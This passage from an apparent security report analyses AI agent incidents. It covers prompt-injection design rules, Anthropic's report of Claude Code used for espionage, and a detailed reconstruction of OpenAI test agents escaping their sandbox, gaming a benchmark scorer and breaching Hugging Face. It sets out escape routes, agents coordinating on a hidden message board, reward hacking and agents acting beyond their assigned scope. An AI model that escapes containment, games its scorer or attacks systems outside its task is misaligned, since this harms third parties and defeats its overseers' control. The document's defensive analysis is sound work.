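In each of Guan's demonstrations, one process read text from strangers, held secrets and could send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) had described this combination the previous June. If the model follows instructions in a stranger's comment as though they came from its user, it can collect the secrets and send them out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but each removal stops the attack at a different point and has different drawbacks.

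Suppose an agent reviews proposed changes to a public project, and someone submits a change with an instruction in its title to find and publish an access key.

The project could keep untrusted text, including the title, away from the agent by running the agent only on changes from known contributors or after a maintainer approves the run. Nx now requires such approval for outside contributors' jobs, though it was defending against a different kind of injection. Limiting runs to known contributors would leave out strangers' changes, which most need a review, and a busy maintainer may approve a run without reading the title closely.

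If the project removes the secrets instead, the agent may still follow instructions in the title, but it has nothing valuable to publish. A mediator can hold the key the agent needs to call its model. This separation has to be thorough. Cline's agent did not hold the publishing credentials, but an attacker could still reach them through a cache that looked unrelated.

It is hard to stop an agent that has read the title and found the key from sending the key out. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses would not prevent this, because in the demonstrations the credentials left through GitHub, which the agent had to contact to do its job. The project would have to restrict what the agent can write there, for instance to labels from a fixed list. That would suit an agent that sorts bug reports, but not one that reviews code, which has to write comments. For a reviewing agent on a public project,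 removing the secrets is probably the most practical choice, since the agent can still read everything and write freely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, so it also covers attacks like the one on Amazon Q, where the planted prompt was meant to delete data and needed no channel for sending anything out.

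The rule doesn't fully cover these cases. An agent that accepts text only from trusted sources would still have accepted the Amazon Q update. If a user installs ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite by hand, the stolen data never passes through the agent.

Another serious objection is that a useful coding agent tends to need all three properties. It reads other people's code, works with private repositories and changes things. Meta admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, and that a user might confirm a warning without thinking. To make the rule easier to work with, it suggests that an agent can start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Vendors also sell filters meant to recognise hostile text, but Willison is suspicious of them. He argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would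 be a failure in web security, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through.

### When the attacker is the customer

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations. Here the agent's users were the attackers, whereas in all the earlier cases the user was a victim or at least a target. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The report names none of the victims.

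The operators ran several instances of Claude Code with ordinary open-source security testing tools. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and told the model they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The agent then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by value. In one example from Anthropic, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while its operator spent two to ten minutes.

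Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and volume of requests but doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentage, so the figure is best read as "most of the work." The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so its operators had to check its claims.

Human operators approved the important steps, including when the agent could move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, when it could use stolen credentials and what data it should take. An approval step relies on the person in charge of the agent, who in this case was the attacker. The same problem affects every other control that depends on the agent's user. The attackers owned the machines the agent ran on, so they chose its permission rules and could decide whether to sandbox it.

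Restrictions on the victims' own coding agents would have made no difference, because none of those agents took part. (Meta says its rule does not protect against AI that makes attackers more capable.) The victims still had ordinary defences, such as fixing known flaws and limiting what each credential can access, which work whether a person or an agent is trying to get in. Only the provider of the attackers' agent could act against the agent itself, through the attackers' accounts and the requests they sent.

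Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection, but some intrusions had succeeded by the time Anthropic had mapped the operation. Checking each request separately would probably have missed most of the intrusions, because the operators had designed the individual tasks to look harmless.

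Stricter detection can hinder honest customers, since security firms run many of the same tools for legitimate tests. A provider could instead check the customer's identity and require proof that a firm has permission to test a particular target. That would address the lie GTG-1002 told, although attackers using stolen or fraudulent accounts could still pass these checks. A ban works only on the provider's own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it would have no way of knowing if the group moved to another company's model or to one run on the group's own hardware.

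## Incident report: how OpenAI's test agents reached the internet in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out through an internal server that OpenAI let them use to download software packages. No one had picked Hugging Face as a target, whereas in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people picked the targets and an agent did most of the work.

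The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The report admits several failures, but the company had reason to choose its words carefully. The Alabama attorney general's office had sent it a subpoena that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides a partial check. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's account is the only one for the events of May and of 19 July.

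### One permitted server

Each training or test run had its own container, in which the agent typically had a shell, Python and some way to install packages, and for certain tasks a browser. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, so taking over the container would not by itself give an agent a way out. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated."

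Programs need packages, though, and most packages come from public registries. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages from the registries and stores them. Agents got their packages from Artifactory, which had an internet connection. In some runs, agents could also read web content through a second intermediary that OpenAI calls WebCache, which applied central rules to what it fetched.

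The arrangement is common, and it is safe as long as the intermediary performs only its intended function. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains that people who write a list of permitted destinations usually ask what data could leave through each one, but tend not to ask what else the agent could contact if it took over that destination. Everything an agent could affect in that way is its transitive reach. An OpenAI container might directly reach only a single server, but according to GitLab that server could contact the whole internet.

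Many runs also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its list of events, but agents were able to leave files on the server with it. Runs that were supposed to be separate could therefore leave files for one another. The shared credential also made it harder to tell which model had done what, which was one purpose of the network controls.

### From a spreadsheet task to an administrator's account

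In the first escape attempt that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to get Artifactory to contact outside addresses on its behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

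Four days later another agent lacked a protein database file. It wrote in its reasoning that an agent in another environment might have the file, and it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents didn't need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential allowed it. The separation between runs failed, and the obvious way to enforce it would have been to give each run its own credential, limited to reading packages.

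By 26 May agents had gained internet access through a flaw in Artifactory, partly with the help of information from the board. The container's own network limit was still in place, but Artifactory failed to control where it would connect for a caller. A firewall that let the server contact only the registries it needed would have blocked most destinations even with the flaw present. It isn't clear how far the access went at first. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents could reach arbitrary outside hosts on 26 May, but the first request to an arbitrary destination is dated 4 June.

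On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to act on Hugging Face. Using access tokens they had found that users had publicly exposed, they created a repository and then a small relay program. WebCache was meant to let runs read internet content, but it evidently also forwarded requests that made changes on other people's sites. The missing control was a rule limiting it to reading. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this episode with the July intrusion.

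An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time, but the runs continued. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test used the shared credential to obtain an administrator's credential for Artifactory. They exploited a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker did not yet know about, in an old function for renewing credentials. The flaw let an ordinary user gain administrator access.

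OpenAI could have made the flaw unreachable before anyone knew about it, when there was no fix to install. A container that downloads packages does not need to contact the functions that renew credentials or administer the server, and GitLab recommends blocking all such routes. This applies default denial to a single server, and it would have worked without anyone knowing which function was faulty.

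The agents kept administrator control for more than a week. They created accounts and ran commands on the server until the volume of their activity made it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's staff investigated the next day, found the unauthorised accounts and took the server offline. They brought up a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the routes that agents had used and restricted the requests they could make to the server. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

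### Less than two days

The repairs had some effect. On the afternoon of 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But shortly after midnight on 8 July (in universal time, which OpenAI uses throughout), an agent used a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same product to open an open-source project's public bug-tracking page. GitLab describes the administrator flaw as part of the July escape, but in OpenAI's chronology agents exploited it in June and the rebuild closed it.

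OpenAI had closed specific routes but kept a design in which a server the agents could reach was also connected to the internet. It then depended on Artifactory having no other flaw that the agents could find. The missing control was still a firewall around the server.

Removing the shared credential didn't stop the agents from communicating either. On 8 July they found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt Artifactory server. They organised these messages more than the earlier ones, sorting them into categories, addressing some to particular agents and using a method for settling conflicts. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board to share information between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

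An episode on 9 July shows most clearly which boundary was weak. One agent obtained root access, or full control, on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. A second agent did the same that night and then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, the one destination those controls allowed. The sandbox had failed to separate the agent from the machine, but the outbound controls held everywhere else, even against an agent with full control of that machine.

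On 9 July, agents also used another zero-day to replace a trusted container image (the template from which a container starts) in Artifactory's cache with one of their own. If OpenAI's system had started a test target from that image, the agents' code would have run on the machine they were supposed to break into. OpenAI found no sign that any run had loaded it. The weak point was a shared cache, as at Cline. Checking each image against a fingerprint recorded in advance would probably have exposed the substitution.

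On 13 July, agents used another zero-day to run their own code on Artifactory and steal the key it uses to sign credentials, so they became administrators again. By then, agents had also been inside Hugging Face's systems for two days.

### The kernel flaw of 19 July

On 19 July agents identified a recently published vulnerability in the Linux kernel of the machine that ran one of the Artifactory containers. They used it to escape the container and gain root access on the host, which was their last advance inside OpenAI's systems.

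Containers share the host's kernel, a weakness that iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* summarizes as "Containers don't contain." Two controls were missing: a kernel fix for the vulnerability, and a virtual machine between the container and the host that ran other services. OpenAI calls the vulnerability recent but doesn't say when a fix became available, so it is hard to tell whether the company was slow to install it or had only a few days to do so.

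The host also held credentials for systems beyond itself. The agents used them to become administrators of a cluster (a group of machines under common management) and read 956 stored secrets, including some for the tool OpenAI used to detect intrusions. This was another case of ambient authority, this time on a server. Narrower credentials would have limited what the agents could do with root access to one machine.

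In a separate run on the same day, agents using a different internal model found the signing key that other agents had stolen on 13 July. Earlier agents had left it in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents used it to make themselves administrators. Requiring a login for the cache and replacing the signing key, both ordinary measures, would have prevented this, although OpenAI apparently did not yet know about the theft.

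OpenAI says none of the activity against its own infrastructure contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Any assessment of the environment should still include that activity, because it shows what agents could reach within the company's systems. The list of events also shows that at 17:34 that afternoon, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests, an agent solved its assigned challenge, apparently by developing the exploit the test required.

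### Tasks that no model had solved

The test was ExploitGym, which was described in a paper that appeared on 11 May 2026 (Willison, 2026). It has 898 tasks, each of which asks an agent to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The test's makers had suggested that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later checked its records and found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, about 22%.

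Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no model had solved. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. It seems clear that failure at the assigned task had a lot to do with the search for another route. The episodes in May began similarly, when an agent could not get a file it needed.

The 93% figure doesn't separate the difficulty of a task from the time an agent spent on it. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with more room to reason took part in the message board more often. An agent that solves its task early stops working and has no further chance to explore the server. Part of the 93% may therefore reflect long runs, which would have given agents more chances to come across the board whatever they were working on.

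OpenAI said in its July statement that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The outside investigators give another explanation, which Forlini (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By their account, within hours of finding each other on the board, agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task without solving it. They then spent most of their effort on getting the automatic scorer to accept such answers as genuine, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

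The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, so their explanation deserves more weight than OpenAI's early one. Reasoning text may omit part of what led to an action, but these models produced it before they acted, so it is better evidence than the "confession" at PocketOS.

An internal research model, never meant for release, drove most of the July activity. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded unwanted behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed the systems around them more often as training progressed.

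Willison (2026) suspects that the most important fact about the May events is that they happened in training. If an agent gets out during training and completes its task that way, the reward makes similar behaviour more likely in future, whereas getting out during a test leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI's report supports this, because the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July reportedly used a model trained during the weeks when the first board and the internet connection were available. The evidence is a comparison after the fact, since nobody has trained the same model without that exposure, but it is a good reason to treat a leak during training as urgent even when it does no damage outside.

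### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI ran these tests without the protections its products have. The classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests were off. The agents also lacked the system prompts used in products, which include instructions to stay within bounds. No second model reviewed the agents' riskier actions the way Auto-review does in Codex.

OpenAI had to run the test without the classifiers. It says they would have flagged the answers to ExploitGym as unsafe, so there would have been little to measure. The case for going without the other two safeguards is weaker. A reviewer could in principle allow attacks on the assigned target but refuse attacks on the server that supplies packages, and OpenAI would still learn how well the model hacks.

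OpenAI has since tried both. In preliminary experiments, agents with the harness and system prompt that customers get were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI has an interest in the outcome and already knew what to look for. Flagging most dangerous actions may also be insufficient. In July, a single missed action might have been enough, because one agent could post a working method for hundreds of others to use.

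Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt the agents received, so it is also unclear what they had been told. GitLab reports that one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its instructions, but continued anyway. If so, the instructions stated a limit that nothing enforced for that action, as with Crane's rules at PocketOS. A system prompt is the same kind of limit, even if it works a hundred times better than having none. Because the safeguards in and around the model had been deliberately reduced, the network had to contain the agents almost by itself.

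### A rare confluence, or an ordinary failure?

OpenAI's report attributes the agents' conduct to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events," including impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. Its security chapter also cites previously unknown vulnerabilities and indirect network paths, and acknowledges that some controls needed strengthening.

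Critics had already rejected that kind of explanation in July. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, Klonick (2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Klonick argues that OpenAI described its poor controls as proof of how capable its models are, and that the evidence shows an ordinary company cutting corners. Newport also considers OpenAI's sloppiness the real issue, since agents in this kind of test are built to get around restrictions.

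Experts also disagree about whether to call the agent "rogue." In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says the agent had not gone rogue, because somebody gave it a task and it cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, and doesn't accept that hacking another company counts as following orders. Both can be right about the model, but neither view settles whether the containment was adequate. Hobbhahn says a company building AI has to be able to contain it.

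OpenAI has a fair point about the attack. Agents found new flaws in a commercial product in June and again on 8, 9 and 13 July, and few security teams would have planned for such an attack from inside their own test environment. Klonick's claim that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" doesn't fit well with the technical report, which came out four weeks after Klonick wrote that. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing itself was "totally normal" and that the capability of the models was what had changed.

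It is harder to accept that the combination was rare. The test's makers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Between 26 May and 8 July they defeated the same server three times: to reach the internet, to become administrators, and to reach the internet again. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. That account is second-hand, but the events of June alone were reason enough to keep hacking tests switched off for longer than two days. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois similarly argues that OpenAI relied on a judgement of risk made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the risk each time an agent acquired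 a new capability.

The critics are also right that hardly any of the missing controls required knowledge of the flaws. Separate read-only credentials, blocked administrative routes and a firewall around Artifactory are standard practice, and each would have removed something the agents used. This was an ordinary containment failure, and the unusual strength of the attack is a reason to expect more from the containment. Other companies that run agents behind a package server have the same weakness if that server can connect anywhere.

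How much further OpenAI should have gone is debatable. Saxe suggests it should have cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely, though he says he doesn't know the details of the setup. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that giving the sandboxed agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary." A firewall that allowed only package registries would have been a smaller change, but an imperfect one, because some registries accept public uploads. In July the agents used somebody's account on such a platform to store stolen credentials and other material.

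Loading a fixed set of packages before each run would also close that route. But an agent that needed a missing package would be stuck, and the stuck agents were the ones that looked for a way out. OpenAI would therefore have had to check that agents could complete every task with what was in the container, which it says is difficult to guarantee at the scale of its training runs.

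## Incident reports: how model-hosting platforms were entered

OpenAI's agents could reach the internet by 8 July 2026 and got inside Hugging Face on 11 July, when one of them published a dataset there. Hugging Face's purpose is to host files that the public uploads, so it could hardly block uploads. The damage depended on what a file could access once one of the platform's machines had opened it.

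Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 27 July it published a much longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reprints the summary of that reconstruction in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report covers the same days from the agents' side, so readers can check the two companies' accounts against each other.

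### What happens to an uploaded dataset

Hugging Face can show visitors the first rows of a dataset before they download it. To build this preview, a processing worker has to open and read the uploader's files. The uploader can also supply a short configuration that lists the parts of the dataset and where to find them. These workers ran in containers under Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers across many machines. They also had credentials for other systems, presumably so they could fetch files and save results.

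Many dataset file formats do more than store values. HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, lets a file keep some of its values in a separate file and store only a pointer to them, which is convenient for researchers with data on several disks. But someone who uploads an HDF5 file to a server can aim the pointer at one of the server's own files, and the program reading the dataset will return that file's contents as if they were rows of data. The server may therefore expose secrets before running any of the uploader's code.

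A configuration is more dangerous when a program treats parts of it as a template, which is text with gaps that the program fills by evaluating small expressions. Unless the program restricts these expressions, they can call other functions of the programming language, including ones that run commands. The agents used both weaknesses at Hugging Face. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* concludes that the trust boundary in this case was a configuration file. According to OpenAI, the agents also found a memory error that made a worker return a small piece of memory next to the data it was supposed to read.

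Hugging Face is unusually exposed to this kind of attack. Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that it has more interfaces running untrusted models and code than he can count.

### From exposed tokens to 41 workers

Publishing a dataset requires an account. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the agents' message board. A platform can search public files for its own tokens and cancel any it finds. This would have made these credentials useless, but it would probably only have delayed the agents, since anyone can register. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public evidence, reports that agents also tried to build programs to solve the puzzles that block automated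 sign-ups.

The dataset of 11 July used the HDF5 pointer. A worker opened it and returned its own source code and its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Operators often put keys and passwords there, and this environment contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The platform's disclosure of 16 July described both entry routes as ways to run code, but according to the later timeline and OpenAI's report, this one only read files. A rule against running commands would therefore not have prevented the leak.

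Agents in other test runs repeated the trick and shared a stolen credential on the message board. Later that day, an agent used the template weakness to run a command on a worker. As far as OpenAI knows, this was the first time its agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then built a small program to control workers remotely. The program fetched instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results to the same place.

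That choice of channel made the traffic hard to block, because even a firewall that let workers contact only Hugging Face would have allowed it, as with GitHub in Guan's demonstrations. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. The workers all did the same job, so it isn't surprising that the same method worked on more than one.

### The host machine and the clusters

At Hugging Face, a worker's container was supposed to isolate it from the host machine. An agent got from a compromised worker to the host by using access to Kubernetes, the system that managed the containers, to enter a privileged container, which is allowed to act on the host itself. The agent then had root access on at least one production machine. Control of a host includes any cloud and cluster credentials present on it, as IMDA, a Singapore government agency, explains in a note on the incident. OpenAI's agents needed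 a flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a host inside OpenAI on 19 July. At Hugging Face, by OpenAI's account, they used Kubernetes permissions, which a worker that builds previews has little reason to hold.

Some access limits held. One agent running GPT-5.6 obtained temporary credentials that identified it as a production machine. The credentials let it read about that machine and the containers on it, but Kubernetes blocked its attempts to list more of the cluster or read its stored secrets. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents still read one secret object, which contained 136 keys. When that many keys are stored together, a single permission granted by mistake or for convenience can expose all of them.

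Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a worker's Kubernetes identity to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. It used that secret to list about 54 destinations. Early the next morning, agents started a privileged container with access to the host's files in one connected cluster, and another container in a second cluster. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes this stage of the attack as finding "the one credential scoped to everything instead of to one thing." Hugging Face had divided its systems into separate clusters, but the access tool connected them.

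According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. How much control they had is a little unclear, because OpenAI's report describes their access to one cluster both as equivalent to an administrator's and as a read-only inventory. Their control of the other cluster is clearer, because they started a privileged container there, which they could not have done with read-only access.

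Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for 11 July alone. The total may be higher, because hundreds of agents took part and Hugging Face worked mainly from logs on one outside machine they used. But the count is large enough to explain why the company says, in a passage Willison quotes, that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." An attacker that tries thousands of things is much more likely to find an over-broad credential that a human intruder might have missed over one weekend.

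Akamai argues that none of the techniques used inside Hugging Face would have surprised a professional security tester in 2015. That seems fair for the steps after the first worker, though Akamai sells security products and so has some interest in that conclusion. The argument also suggests that defence against such agents can start with well-known fixes.

### The private network and the source code

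Hugging Face also restricted which networks could reach its private code repositories. Its staff presumably connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which treats an enrolled computer as if it were inside the company. Between 11 and 13 July, agents took VPN credentials from the compromised systems and enrolled a container hosted by another company. This got them past the network restriction, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

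On 13 July an agent used a stolen key to change a private repository and open a draft proposal to merge the change. This triggered the repository's build pipeline, which ran the agent's code and sent a signal to an outside address. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached a release.

This was probably the most dangerous point in the intrusion for people outside Hugging Face, because the company publishes software libraries that developers install on their own machines. A malicious version would have spread much as the Nx packages did. Hugging Face says it checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. But the build pipeline had already run code for the agents, and Dubach cautions that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean they lacked the access to write one.

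### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agents also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. Dubach adds that they reached one internal database, although Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from it and no changes made from the machines it examined.

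Besides the five datasets, an agent downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account, according to OpenAI. The agent had forged an access token with signing material stolen from Hugging Face, so the platform accepted it as real. SANS, a security training organisation, understates what was taken when it tells prospective students that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken.

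The figure of five reflects what the agents were looking for more than how well the platform protected its datasets. Neither company says how many other accounts a forged token like this one could have opened. The agents were looking for material about their test, and Swarm traces reports that they searched for it in Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging system. An attacker who wanted customers' unpublished models might have taken far more with the same access.

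The agents also passed files to one another through public repositories on Hugging Face, sometimes without encryption. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored report from a threat-intelligence team, catalogued 544 objects in two of these repositories and retrieved 510, including the agents' tools, command output and stolen files with their contents largely intact. At least one outsider therefore has copies of stolen files, and others could have made copies while the repositories were public. Replacing a leaked key makes copies of it useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a leaked private dataset.

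### The application on Modal

The container that agents added to the VPN ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had put an application there to compile and run submitted code, apparently for CyberGym tests, and had left it open to the internet without a login. An agent found the application, obtained root access inside the customer's container, and used the container as the base for the campaign. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its timeline on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had deployed the application and given it the CyberGym name. The maintainers of ExploitGym were not involved.

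Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) called this the second company that the agents had hacked. Modal objects to that kind of description and says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." The agent ran its code inside one customer's container, within Modal's normal sandbox, and no other customer's work was affected. OpenAI's investigation reached the same conclusion. Its report also says the agent exploited the application to gain a root shell, so the customer was still broken into, even though the application was designed to run anyone's code.

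Modal's sandbox protected Modal and its other customers, as designed, but it did not protect Hugging Face because the agents had no need to break out of it. The container already gave them what they needed, a computer that could connect freely to the internet. From there they queried online services with exposed credentials, forwarded requests through temporary tunnels, and published results to Hugging Face's repositories. The container had no direct route into Hugging Face's clusters. The agents first got in through the malicious datasets, and later through the VPN with stolen keys.

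Requiring a login or restricting outbound connections would have made the application much less useful to an intruder. A login would have kept strangers out, and Modal says that sandboxes are never exposed without one by default. Restricting outbound connections would have helped even after a break-in, since a service that compiles and tests submitted code needs few of them, perhaps none. Modal recommends both controls, along with limiting which addresses may connect. It leaves the decision to its customers, which is reasonable because they run very different programs, but the harm from skipping these precautions falls on others.

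### Uploads that attack the people who download them

A malicious upload can also leave the hosting platform unharmed and attack whoever downloads it. For years, people usually saved models in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, using Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, which can include function calls. Someone who loads a malicious pickle file without restrictions therefore runs the attacker's code under their own account.

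Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors to avoid this. A safetensors file contains a description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and the format has no way to include instructions for the computer to run. The program that reads the file could still have a bug that an attacker could exploit, but the format leaves far fewer ways to attack.

A safer format does not protect a user who runs a separate program from the same repository. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found such a program in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository imitated Privacy Filter, a tool OpenAI had released in April to find and remove personal information from text. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word.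 The Hacker News (2026) reports that users were told to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, a file called loader.py then fetched and ran malware that steals information.

The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and quotes HiddenLayer's view that the attackers had almost certainly inflated both. The number of victims is unknown and could be a small fraction of the download count. The inflated figures put the repository on the trending list, which made it look as if other people had already tried it. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

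The malware ran with the access of the person who started it, as ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites did, so the attackers did not have to break into Hugging Face. A coding agent told to set up the model might have followed the same instructions with the same access.

### Controls on the worker

A platform can't count on finding every flaw in the programs that read uploads, so it has to plan for an uploader taking control of a worker. The most useful measure is to keep anything worth stealing off the worker. A separate service could give each worker a single dataset and collect the preview, so the worker would need no lasting credentials for storage, databases or the cluster. The environment that the malicious HDF5 file returned would then have contained no production keys.

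Cutting off the worker's network access is also worthwhile, but removing the credentials matters more. Without network access, the five-second command channel would have been broken, but the first theft would still have succeeded because the worker returned the stolen environment in the preview, which the service has to show to the uploader.

Running each job in its own microVM and destroying it afterwards would make it harder for an attacker to reach the host or keep control of a worker. The worker should also have no Kubernetes permissions and no route to the cloud metadata service, which gives a machine its credentials. Starting a microVM for every file takes time and money, which matters on a platform with many uploads. Using microVMs only for formats with a history of security problems would be cheaper, but someone would then have to predict which formats are risky.

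If a worker is still compromised, separate clusters can limit the damage to one cluster, provided that no shared tool or key connects them. Each cluster needs its own credentials, and the access tool should not accept a worker's identity. Hugging Face says it has added stricter admission controls, which are checks a cluster runs before starting a container. Such a check can reject any container that requests access to the host's files, and would probably have blocked the privileged container of 12 July if it had applied in that cluster.

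Hugging Face has also closed the two paths that the agents used to get in. It could go further and deny file features by default, building previews only for simple formats, with pointers and templates switched off. Some researchers would lose their previews, though they could still share the files.

### Controls for the person downloading

People who download models should prefer safetensors to pickle files, and treat any script that comes with a model as untrusted code. Platforms can scan uploaded pickle files and scripts for malicious code. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls in a pickle file has the same weakness as Roy's list of forbidden commands, because it misses any call that isn't on its list. The privacy-filter script fetched the malware when it ran, so a scan of the repository could find only the loader. Scanning can still catch crude or repeated attacks before anyone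 downloads them, without changing how users work.

An unfamiliar model that needs its own code belongs in a sandbox with no personal files, no stored passwords and, if possible, no network access. This takes some extra setup, and a model that has to download further parts will fail until the user permits the addresses it needs. It is still much less burdensome than HiddenLayer's advice to anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter on Windows, which was to assume that the whole system was compromised.

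## Incident reports: agents with internet access that went beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to get past a package server to reach the internet. In several other cases that became public that summer, the agents already had internet access, so they could reach other people's systems without breaking out of a sandbox. Some of these agents were in security tests that were meant to be offline, and others had been given access deliberately.

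### Tests that were meant to be offline

AI developers hire the company Irregular to test their models' hacking ability before release. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each disclosed that their models attacked real organisations during these tests.

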